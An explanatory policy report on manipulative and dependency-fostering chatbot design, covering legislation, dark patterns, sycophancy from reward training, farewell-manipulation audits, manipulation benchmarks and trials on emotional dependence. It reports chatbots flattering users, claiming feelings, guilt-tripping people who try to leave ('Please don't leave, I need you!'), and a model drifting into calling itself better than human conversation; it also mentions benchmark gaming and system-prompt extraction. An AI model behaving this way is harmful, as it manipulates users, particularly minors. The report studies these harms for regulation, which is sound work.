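# Restricting manipulative and dependency-fostering design in consumer AI, especially for minors

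## Chatbots, manipulative design and emotional dependence

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which are statistical systems trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. People use chatbots mostly to look things up, do schoolwork and draft documents. Many also talk to them about friends, worries and romantic relationships, and some come to rely on them for comfort.

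Lawmakers in several countries have begun to regulate how chatbots behave towards these users, including whether they may flatter a child, claim to have feelings, or plead with her when she tries to log off. American state legislators introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS).

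### Companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants

A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is an AI system that holds human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs across many sessions. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a chatbot that its maker offers for any task.

Statutes draw the boundary between companion apps and general-purpose chatbots in different places. The choice matters because most people who want comfort from a chatbot do not go to a companion app. JCOTS cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support had used a product marketed for companionship. Among American teenagers, 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. The products have also become more alike. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief, points out that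 ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI now have companion features.

JCOTS concludes that policy should not distinguish companion products from other chatbots that people use for company, but its own evidence suggests the distinction has some value. In one study it cites, researchers posed as adolescents in a health crisis and tested 25 chatbots. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. A law limited to companion apps would cover the products with the weakest safeguards but miss most of the users.

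### How many people use them

The latest national figures for children come from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. It found that 77% of teenagers had used AI chatbots or companions in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. Nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used one, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. Adults use chatbots less. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily.

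It is much harder to measure how many people confide in chatbots, mainly because the questions differ from survey to survey. In the February survey, 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from them, about twice the share of all adults (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

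Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), based on a survey in autumn 2025, found that 12% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) covered a slightly older group, aged 12 to 21, and asked specifically about mental health advice. It found that 19.2% had sought such advice from chatbots, and nearly two-thirds of those users had told nobody, as reported in Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults have sought mental health advice from AI chatbots* (2026). Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) asked a broader question and found a higher figure. Among the 9- to 17-year-olds who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is about a third of all the children surveyed.

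Two higher figures are widely cited but need careful interpretation. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) put the share at 72%. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which included ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that nearly two-thirds of 5,500 students used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or in moments of distress. Those students are not a national sample, because they came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the charity that ran the survey, according to The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A cautious reading of the evidence is that between one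 in eight and one in three young Americans have taken personal troubles to a chatbot.

### Dark patterns

Harry Brignull, a British user interface designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 and set up a website to collect examples. He was thinking of the tricks used by online shops and subscription services, such as adding an item to a customer's basket unasked, letting people join with one click but making them sit through a long phone call to leave, or labelling the button for refusing an offer "No thanks, I don't like saving money".

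The term "dark pattern" entered American law through privacy statutes. The California Privacy Rights Act, which voters approved in 2020, defines it as a user interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Under the act, agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent.

This definition depends on effect, so a regulator need not prove that anyone intended to trick the user. That suits chatbots, whose makers often do not know in advance what the software will output. The term "user interface" fits chatbots less well, because the drafters were thinking of screens on which people click "agree". A lawyer could dispute whether a sentence in a conversation is part of an interface.

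The definition also protects autonomy, a person's ability to decide for herself, as distinct from her welfare. Someone who knowingly chats until three in the morning has exercised her autonomy, however tired she is the next day. Some definitions also cover welfare. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026) includes deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine autonomy or well-being, and JCOTS includes manipulative features that put engagement ahead of well-being. A welfare test covers more cases, but it requires showing what is bad for users, and JCOTS concedes that there is little population-level causal evidence. Social media laws use a related term, "addictive feature", for a design element such as infinite scroll or autoplay that prolongs use beyond what the user intended.

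Autonomy also separates manipulation from persuasion. Suppose an operator (the person or company that makes a chatbot available) wants a student to stay another ten minutes. The chatbot could tell her that one more practice question would cover the topic she keeps getting wrong. That is persuasion, because she can weigh the reason and go to bed anyway. It could falsely warn her that her notes will vanish if she leaves, which is deception, a practice consumer law has long dealt with. Or it could make her feel guilty about leaving. This is manipulation, because it exploits a weak point in her judgement and gives her no reason that bears on whether she should stay, and it need not involve any false statement.

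Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that it does, defining manipulation as covertly exploiting another person's weaknesses as a decision-maker. The usual counter-example is the guilt trip, which people often recognise and still give in to.

Chatbots seem to provide more counter-examples to the idea that recognising manipulation protects people from it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people correctly identified that an assistant was steering their choices as consumers but still frequently picked the option it promoted. The paper's own experiment, in which 150 people worked through conversations with scripted manipulative turns, provides less direct evidence. Participants flagged the chatbot's false claims to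 have human emotions or experience more often than any other tactic, but only 14% of the time. When the chatbot used that tactic, they followed its recommendation 73.3% of the time, but this figure combines flagged and unflagged turns. This matters for the choice of remedy, because a warning label that helps against unnoticed influence probably does much less once the user has noticed it.

### From buttons to conversation

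The difference between manipulative menus and manipulative conversation is easiest to see when a user tries to leave. In 2025, Character.AI's account-deletion screen warned users that they would lose, among other things, "the love that we shared". *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) opens with this quotation. The wording is emotional, but the screen is a conventional dark pattern, with fixed text that anyone can photograph and send to a regulator. Bernstein quotes a companion chatbot's message to a user who was leaving: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" A chatbot can generate such a message for one user at one moment, and the next user may get a different message or none.

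Chatbots can also use what a person has told them to sell products and prolong conversations. A pre-ticked box adds the same insurance to every customer's order, but a chatbot that has stored a user's account of her money troubles can bring up a paid plan while advising her about them. Autoplay starts another video for everyone, while a chatbot can end its answer with a question about the quarrel a user has just described.

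Poonsiriwong and colleagues contrast older dark patterns, which are fixed parts of a screen, with conversational ones, which emerge from the dialogue and adapt to the person. Conversational dark patterns are mixed in with helpful replies, so users don't know which replies to distrust. In their experiment, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative turns. Investigators need the company's logs or many trial conversations, because one screenshot is weak evidence of what a chatbot usually does.

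It is also less clear who is responsible for the words. Probably no employee wrote "I need you", but the company chose the training data, standing instructions and tuning method, which make such a sentence more or less likely. The standard example is flattery, or what researchers call sycophancy, in which a chatbot gives praise or agreement to please the user rather than because it is warranted. JCOTS traces it partly to a training step in which human raters score a model's answers, because people tend to like being agreed with.

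Other features are more clearly product design choices. Companies build persistent memory, which lets a chatbot use earlier conversations in later ones, and they can switch it off. The same is true of notifications. Many of these features also have good uses, which is the main difficulty with banning any of them outright. JCOTS notes that a follow-up question can help someone learn, and that a warm tone can make it easier for people to reflect on themselves.

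### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or emotional regulation (calming down, cheering up) that makes stopping hard or displaces people, sleep or school. A student who uses ChatGPT every afternoon for chemistry, and would switch to a textbook if the service went down, is a frequent user but is not emotionally dependent. A boy who has spent a year writing stories with a chatbot character, and would miss it, has an attachment, as people do to pets and characters in novels. It becomes dependence if he cannot settle at night without the chatbot, tries to cut down and fails, or stops seeing his friends.

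Researchers have not agreed on a definition of the related idea of chatbot addiction. Shen and colleagues work with six components that the psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed for addictive behaviour in general:

- salience, when the activity dominates a person's thoughts
- mood modification, its use to change how she feels
- tolerance, a need for more and more of it
- withdrawal, distress when it stops
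- conflict with the rest of her life
- relapse after attempts to cut down

An enthusiastic user with no problem might show the first two. Withdrawal, conflict and relapse are the main signs that distinguish dependence from heavy use. Some critics doubt that chatbot addiction is a useful category, because they see too little evidence that people's lives suffer. Shen and colleagues accept that ordinary habits could be mistaken for illness, but think that missing real cases is harmful too.

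Surveys measure emotional dependence only indirectly. Common Sense Media found that 20% of young AI users, and 42% of daily ones, would find a month without AI very or somewhat hard. However, that survey counted search summaries and homework tools as AI, so some of these children may have had schoolwork in mind. Of those who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, a quarter sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. That is closer to a measure of attachment, but it doesn't show whether they could stop. Other answers suggest less dependence. In the October census, only 11% of teenage users enjoyed AI "a lot", and 4% of the young people surveyed named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without, as the Youth AI Safety Institute reports.

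A law that forbids fostering dependence needs a workable way to detect it. An operator can see long sessions, use at two in the morning and users returning an hour after saying goodbye, but not whether a girl has stopped having lunch with her friends.

### What a regulator can do

The tools available to lawmakers are mostly familiar from other consumer products:

- Banning a feature: the operator may not offer it at all, for example messages that make a user feel guilty for leaving.
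- Switching it off by default: persistent memory, say, stays off until the user or a parent turns it on.
- Time limits: the chatbot stops, or displays a reminder to take a break, after a set period.
- Disclosure: a notice tells the user that the chatbot is not human.
- A duty to prevent foreseeable harm: the operator must look for risks and reduce them, by means of its own choosing.
- Audits: an outside examiner tests the product and reports on it.
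- Excluding minors: people under 18, or under another age set by the law, may not use the product or its companion features.

A ban specifies exactly what an operator must remove, but it does not cover tactics the drafters did not think of. A general duty covers new tactics but leads to later disputes about what was foreseeable. Defaults leave the choice to the family, so their effect depends on what the family chooses. JCOTS recommends a combination: a permanent notice, break reminders every two hours, an exit without obstacles, and, for all users, a default version with limited flattery and no romance.

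Excluding minors is the most disputed tool. Bernstein argues that so-called bans on companion chatbots for children are really recalls, like those for cars and medicines, because the product leaves the market only until its maker has shown that it is safe. She adds that no company can risk being the first to make its chatbot less absorbing, because it would lose users to its rivals. She also thinks that adolescents need the friction of real friendships, including the embarrassments and arguments, and that a chatbot which is always available and reassuring takes it away. However, in a survey that JCOTS cites, nearly 40% of teenage companion users said they had carried social skills from the chatbot into real relationships. This figure is self-reported, so it is weak evidence of a benefit, but it does suggest that exclusion would deprive some teenagers of something they value.

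### An invented test conversation

Laws are easier to compare when they apply to the same facts. The following conversation is invented and does not come from any real product. A 15-year-old has quarrelled with a friend. She uses a general-purpose assistant, which produces six messages:

1. A notification on her phone: "I've been thinking about you."
2. A message that raises what she confided two days ago.
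3. A compliment: "You're the wisest person I know."
4. A claim about the two of them: "No one understands you like I do."
5. A reply to her goodnight: "Leaving already? I'll be sad without you."
6. A sales pitch: "Subscribe so I don't forget you."

Nothing here is sexual, violent or about self-harm, so a filter for dangerous content would let all six lines through. Some are fairly innocent on their own. Line 2 relies on persistent memory, but a kind aunt might ask the same question. Line 3 is flattery that many adults would laugh off. Line 4 is worse than it looks, because the girl has just fallen out with a friend and the message gives her a reason not to make up. Line 5 is the guilt trip. Line 6 may be true if the free version does not store old conversations, but it presents a billing option as the end of a relationship. A duty to prevent dependence can cover the whole sequence, while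 a rule against particular features has to be applied one line at a time.

A chatbot's operator may not know whether a user is a minor, which usually means a person under 18, though some rules set the line lower. Some laws therefore require age assurance, which is any method of establishing a user's age or age band, from asking for a date of birth to checking an identity document. Others apply a standard of actual knowledge, under which duties begin only when the operator knows that the user is a minor. Under that standard, if a minor signs up with a false date of birth and nothing else reveals her age, the operator may owe her no more than it owes an adult.

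## How chatbots keep users talking, and how this is measured

In the test conversation, the notification, the reminder of something she had confided and the subscription prompt probably rely on product features. The compliment, the claim to understand her and the guilt trip probably depend mainly on the language model's training and instructions.

### Where the behaviour comes from

A newly trained language model can continue almost any kind of text, including a jealous lover's messages. Companies then narrow its behaviour through post-training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using several "reward signals", and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

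The reward signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and also whether users like it. Chatbots learn to flatter mainly from the signals that reward users' approval. A student who shows a chatbot a weak essay may press thumbs-up if it praises her and thumbs-down if it lists the faults. If enough people do the same, training on their ratings makes the chatbot more likely to praise everyone, even though nobody at the company intended this.

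The operator also writes a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the conversation and is normally hidden from the user. In a companion app, it may define a character's name, temperament and relationship to the user. Character.AI's customers create characters themselves, so a character's possessive goodbye may come partly from another customer's description. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its manipulation tactics markedly in response to both benign and malicious system prompts.

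Companies then choose which version to release, often with an A/B test, in which they give some users the new version and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. The online essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that this amounts to a crude form of reinforcement learning. If a company keeps the updates that raise retention and drops the rest, its product becomes good at retaining users, whatever each update was for.

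How far this applies to ChatGPT depends on how much weight OpenAI gives retention. OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent than about whether users had done what they came for, but that it also watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success. These accounts differ mostly in emphasis. A return rate counts users who found the chatbot helpful and users who could not stay away in the same way.

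A notification restarts a conversation, and memory supplies something personal to put in it. Shen and colleagues cite research which found that notifications, agreeable replies and unpredictable replies may contribute to addictive use. Memory may also make flattery worse. OpenAI saw this in some cases but had no evidence that it happens generally.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case of these causes combining is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model praised users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded on Sunday by changing the system prompt, which took effect quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

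The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the prompts from before and after the withdrawal and found wording that could have encouraged the flattery. OpenAI mentions the prompt only as part of the repair.

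OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that its leaders had received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. OpenAI released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

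The A/B test was bound to miss flattery because it measured user approval, which flattery increases. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune, so a rule that only requires companies to publish such a policy would not have prevented this incident.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that in August 2025 the company added a warning about overuse to ChatGPT and said its new model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic. For an October update, OpenAI added tests for unhealthy emotional reliance, which are graded by language models and, like its sycophancy tests, run by the company itself.

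Users had already saved GPT-4o from retirement once before OpenAI set its retirement for 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day, but that could be about 100,000 people, and many of them protested, Fortune (2026) reported.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

A chatbot's response to a goodbye is easier to measure than flattery, because the user has just said what she wants, whereas someone has to decide whether praise was deserved. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, examined how six companion apps responded to goodbyes. In three sets of real chats, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share passed half in some of the longest conversations.

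In the audit, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion chatbot and then sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each app, and two of the researchers sorted them into six tactics. They counted 59% of PolyBuzz's replies as manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. They counted none from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

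The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31%. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters that appeared on the screen, so those apps' rates partly depend on which characters appeared. The audit also doesn't show why the chatbots replied as they did. The paper suggests that companies may embed these tactics to keep users, but training data or a character's description could produce the same replies. Flourish's result does show that a companion chatbot can let people leave without using these tactics.

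The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each participant talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie, chose a goodbye message and received either a neutral farewell or a manipulative one. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed in the experiment | Average further messages |
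|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Presses the user to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restrains the user, for example by "grabbing" her arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
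| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The paper's main figure, an increase of up to 14 times, fits only the number of messages, and the paper's own averages imply an increase of nearly 16 times. The starting point was very low, and the most effective reply ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") kept people for about 80 seconds longer.

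Curiosity explains part of that reply's effect, but probably only a small part. In a follow-up experiment, it accounted for about six or seven seconds of the extra time. Anger helps explain why people sent more messages after all five tactics, but it did not make them stay longer, probably because they wrote back to object and then left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. This evidence on motives is weaker than the evidence on behaviour, because participants rated their feelings only after the conversation ended. However, the messages are consistent with these ratings. Among 250 participants who wrote back after a manipulative farewell, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it.

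The follow-up experiment, with 1,160 adults, found that the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not depend on a long relationship. In another experiment, 1,137 adults each read one of the exchanges and rated the fictional company behind it. Replies that restrained the user or claimed to need the user made readers more inclined to drop the app and criticise it. The curiosity hook had neither effect, although readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Competition is therefore unlikely to remove the most effective tactic, and a law that forbids only guilt-inducing goodbyes would not cover it.

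All the participants were adults, with an average age in the forties. Teenagers may be more curious, less polite or quicker to leave, but these experiments did not test this. They also covered only the minutes after one conversation, not dependence over months, which the next section discusses.

### Benchmarks of manipulative behaviour

A benchmark is a fixed set of test situations with a scoring rule, so that researchers can compare models on the same task. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, produced the first large one for dark patterns in chatbots. It has 660 prompts in six categories:

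- brand bias: favouring the maker's own products
- user retention: trying to create a sense of friendship
- sycophancy
- anthropomorphisation: presenting the chatbot as a person
- harmful generation: producing dangerous content
- sneaking: changing the meaning of a text while rewording it

The researchers sent each prompt once to 14 models and had three other language models label the answers. On average, 48% of answers showed the dark pattern the prompt was designed to elicit. The rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. User retention appeared in 77% of answers and sycophancy in 13%.

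The average is an imperfect measure of manipulation, partly because it includes harmful content, which is a different problem. In a typical retention prompt, a lonely user says they could use a friend, and a warm answer can count against the model. The sycophancy prompts mostly ask the model to endorse a conspiracy theory or pseudoscience, so a chatbot that tells a teenager they are the wisest person it knows could still get a perfect score on them. The models tested are also long out of date.

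Newer benchmarks use whole conversations. In CogManip, GPT-4o plays a person with a particular weakness and a dilemma, and talks to the tested model for four turns. Each of the 1,000 scenarios also gives the tested model a hidden objective. A version of GPT-4o then reads the tested model's replies and private reasoning, and scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, including emotional blackmail and fostering dependency.

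Yue and colleagues tested 13 models this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150, clearly more than the other nine. All four are highly capable, but GPT-5.4 is too and it scored lower, so capability does not make manipulation inevitable. Flattering feedback was among the most common tactics. Emotional blackmail was rare but was the tactic most strongly associated with the simulated user giving in.

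*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests and the only one with simulated teenagers. Its 809 criteria, drawn from 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks, each describe one good or bad behaviour. Each criterion has three scenarios, and each scenario has a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns and pushed the tested model towards failure. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged whether the behaviour had occurred. Testing ten models produced 48,540 conversations.

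The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. GPT-5.6 Terra avoided it most often (68.4%) and DeepSeek V4 Flash least often (29.8%). The ten models did worse on emotional dependence, avoiding the harmful behaviours in only 35% of conversations. The best, Claude Sonnet 5, avoided them in just under 60%. The models avoided excessive flattery 36.7% of the time, pet names 13.3% and invitations to keep talking 1.7%.

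Each criterion rests on only 60 conversations, so a 1.7% pass rate means that one conversation passed. A criterion that almost every conversation fails may well count ordinary follow-up questions as failures. The comparison between age groups is even less reliable, because each group has only 30 conversations. Models claimed thoughts or feelings about the user ten percentage points more often with teenagers, a difference of about three conversations. Across all the harmful behaviours, the models did slightly better with teenagers than with adults. ImpactBench provides little evidence that chatbots are generally more manipulative towards minors, or that they take much extra care with them.

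### How far a regulator could rely on the scores

In all three benchmarks, language models do most of the labelling, and human reviewers check a sample. Kran and colleagues compared their three model judges with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The judges scored between 0.62 and 0.72 for user retention, which is fairly good. For sycophancy they ranged from 0.27 to 0.73, so the measured rate of sycophancy depends partly on the choice of judge. The Gemini judge was also more lenient than the others about brand bias in Gemini's own answers. ImpactBench has a similar weakness, because the models it used as judge and simulated user were also among the ten it tested, and both ranked near the top.

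When outside experts reviewed a sample of ImpactBench conversations, the judge agreed with the majority of them in 83.3% of cases. But on four criteria that several experts reviewed, any two of them gave the same verdict only between 44% and 73% of the time. Better software won't remove this disagreement, because it is about where warmth ends and manipulation begins. The two coders in the farewell study agreed almost perfectly, but they had devised the categories themselves.

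Single-turn tests probably miss a good deal. In one ImpactBench conversation, a user who felt unheard by a sister asked Gemini 3.7 Flash whether it understood them better than she did. The model first explained how an AI's responses differ from human understanding, but after the user pressed the point, it described itself as a better outlet than "a flawed human conversation". A test that stopped after the first answer would have passed the model. None of the three benchmarks scored the same models in both short and long conversations, so we can't tell from them how well results in one predict results in the other. Six turns is also very short compared with a relationship that lasts for months.

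Simulated users are another weak point. *ChatBench* (2025), which compared simulated and real users on question-answering tasks, found that an untuned simulator failed to reproduce people's mistakes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) argues that benchmarks cannot establish successful manipulation, because that requires a real person to change their mind. This is right about effects, but a law can prohibit attempts to manipulate whether or not they succeed.

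Most benchmarks test models, while the law applies to products, which is the more practical problem for a regulator. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested the models through the developer interface, without the system prompts, memory and safeguards of the finished apps. Such a test leaves out notifications and subscription prompts, and it leaves out memory unless the tester supplies it. The researchers also warn that their scenarios are stress tests, so the failure rates do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. They could not rule out that the models detected the test and responded differently because of it.

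Public benchmarks are also easy to train for. Kran and colleagues recommend using DarkBench to tune the behaviour it measures out of models, which could improve the score more than the product. This matters for rules such as California's, which require companies to cite benchmarks. A regulator could reasonably use the scores to choose which products to examine or to check whether a new version is worse. To show that a company broke the law, it would need evidence closer to the farewell audit, which tested the apps themselves, and transcripts that outside reviewers could check.

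### Tools that warn users

Software that labels manipulation can also warn users during a conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested AI Watchdog, a browser add-on with an animated dog that warns users when its classifier detects a dark pattern. Participants followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations without the tool and 53.7% when it warned them at the moment of manipulation. Briefing people beforehand made no significant difference, and neither did warnings that required a written response.

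The warnings worked even though the people who received them were no better at spotting manipulation themselves. Flattery was especially hard to notice. Participants flagged it 4% of the time and followed the accompanying recommendation 77% of the time. The warnings may have worked because of their timing, since a plain "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the influence of paid promotion in another experiment the paper cites.

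Each group had only about 30 people, who were planning a trip and researching a work presentation. A lonely teenager might ignore the dog or never install it. Another tool, SHIELD, detects attempts by companion chatbots to prolong engagement, but its developers tested it on synthetic single-turn conversations and have not shown that it changes what users do.

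## Whether chatbots make people emotionally dependent

Emotional dependence takes weeks or months to develop, and its cause is hard to identify. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, or chatbots may make people lonely, and a single survey would look much the same either way. Assigning chatbot use at random is the most reliable way to tell these explanations apart.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In March 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week trial in a paper now titled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT and randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more engaging one. They also assigned the topic, with some participants discussing personal matters, some impersonal subjects and some whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, social contact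 with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

The researchers first reported that the voice versions seemed to ease loneliness early on, but their revised paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

We can infer cause only from the comparison between assigned groups, because nobody was assigned to heavy use. Suppose a woman's boyfriend has just left her, and she spends her evenings on ChatGPT because she is lonely. She would appear in the data as a heavy user with poor outcomes even if the chatbot had helped her a little. The chatbot could also have made her lonelier, and we could not tell from the trial which had happened.

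The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) notes this gap in several studies of this kind. Without such a group, the trial's lack of significant effects means only that the versions of ChatGPT did not differ detectably from one another, so it does not show that ChatGPT is harmless. ChatGPT has also changed since the trial, when its main model was the now-retired GPT-4o.

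OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), added an automated analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were uncommon and concentrated among a small number of people, so an average across users could hide a strong effect on a few of them.

### Later trials

A larger British trial did find that a chatbot's manner affects attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 using a steering vector, a mathematical adjustment to a model's internal activity that strengthens or weakens a trait. The coldest version was formal and avoided any relationship. The warmest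 joked, simulated emotion, claimed experiences of its own and acted as if it cared about the relationship. The researchers also randomised the topic (personal matters or British politics) and whether the chatbot could use earlier conversations.

Compared with people who used the relationship-avoiding versions, those who used the relationship-seeking ones were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, felt 10 points better understood and were 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future, all on 100-point scales. People also found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, but the gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

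Kirk and colleagues consider it an early sign of dependence when people come to want a chatbot more but like it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. They estimated that one more person would develop it for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also personal.

This trial is the strongest causal evidence so far that design can increase attachment, but "dependence" overstates what it found. It measured "wanting" as sadness when conversations ended, which rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. That sadness shows attachment, but the trial did not show that participants were unable to stop, and the warmer versions had no detectable effect on their loneliness, social connections or emotional health.

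Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, and the warmest one put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were getting warmer. The median 2025 model scored about 0.28 on the warmth scale, where attachment peaked at 0.5.

Guingrich and Graziano ran a smaller trial with a real companion app. They had 183 adults either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks, and found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that four weeks later the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika. This is evidence against the idea that companion apps make everyone who tries them dependent. It is weaker evidence about people who download one because they are unhappy, since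 these participants were paid volunteers who had not chosen Replika themselves.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with a browser extension blocking the services. Loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect, and that group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

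About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than company, and some said that when they didn't have it, they asked relatives or colleagues for help instead. An assistant may therefore make people slightly lonelier just by being useful. A law that stopped chatbots from flattering users or claiming to have feelings would not prevent this.

The result warrants some caution because participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone who felt unable to stop. Among those who finished the two-week condition, 81% complied fully, so most users of this kind can stop when paid to.

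### Short-term relief and longer-term loneliness

Julian De Freitas, who led the farewell study, and other colleagues also found that companion chatbots reduced adults' loneliness because users felt heard, according to Kim, Xie and Yang's *I am here for you* (2025).

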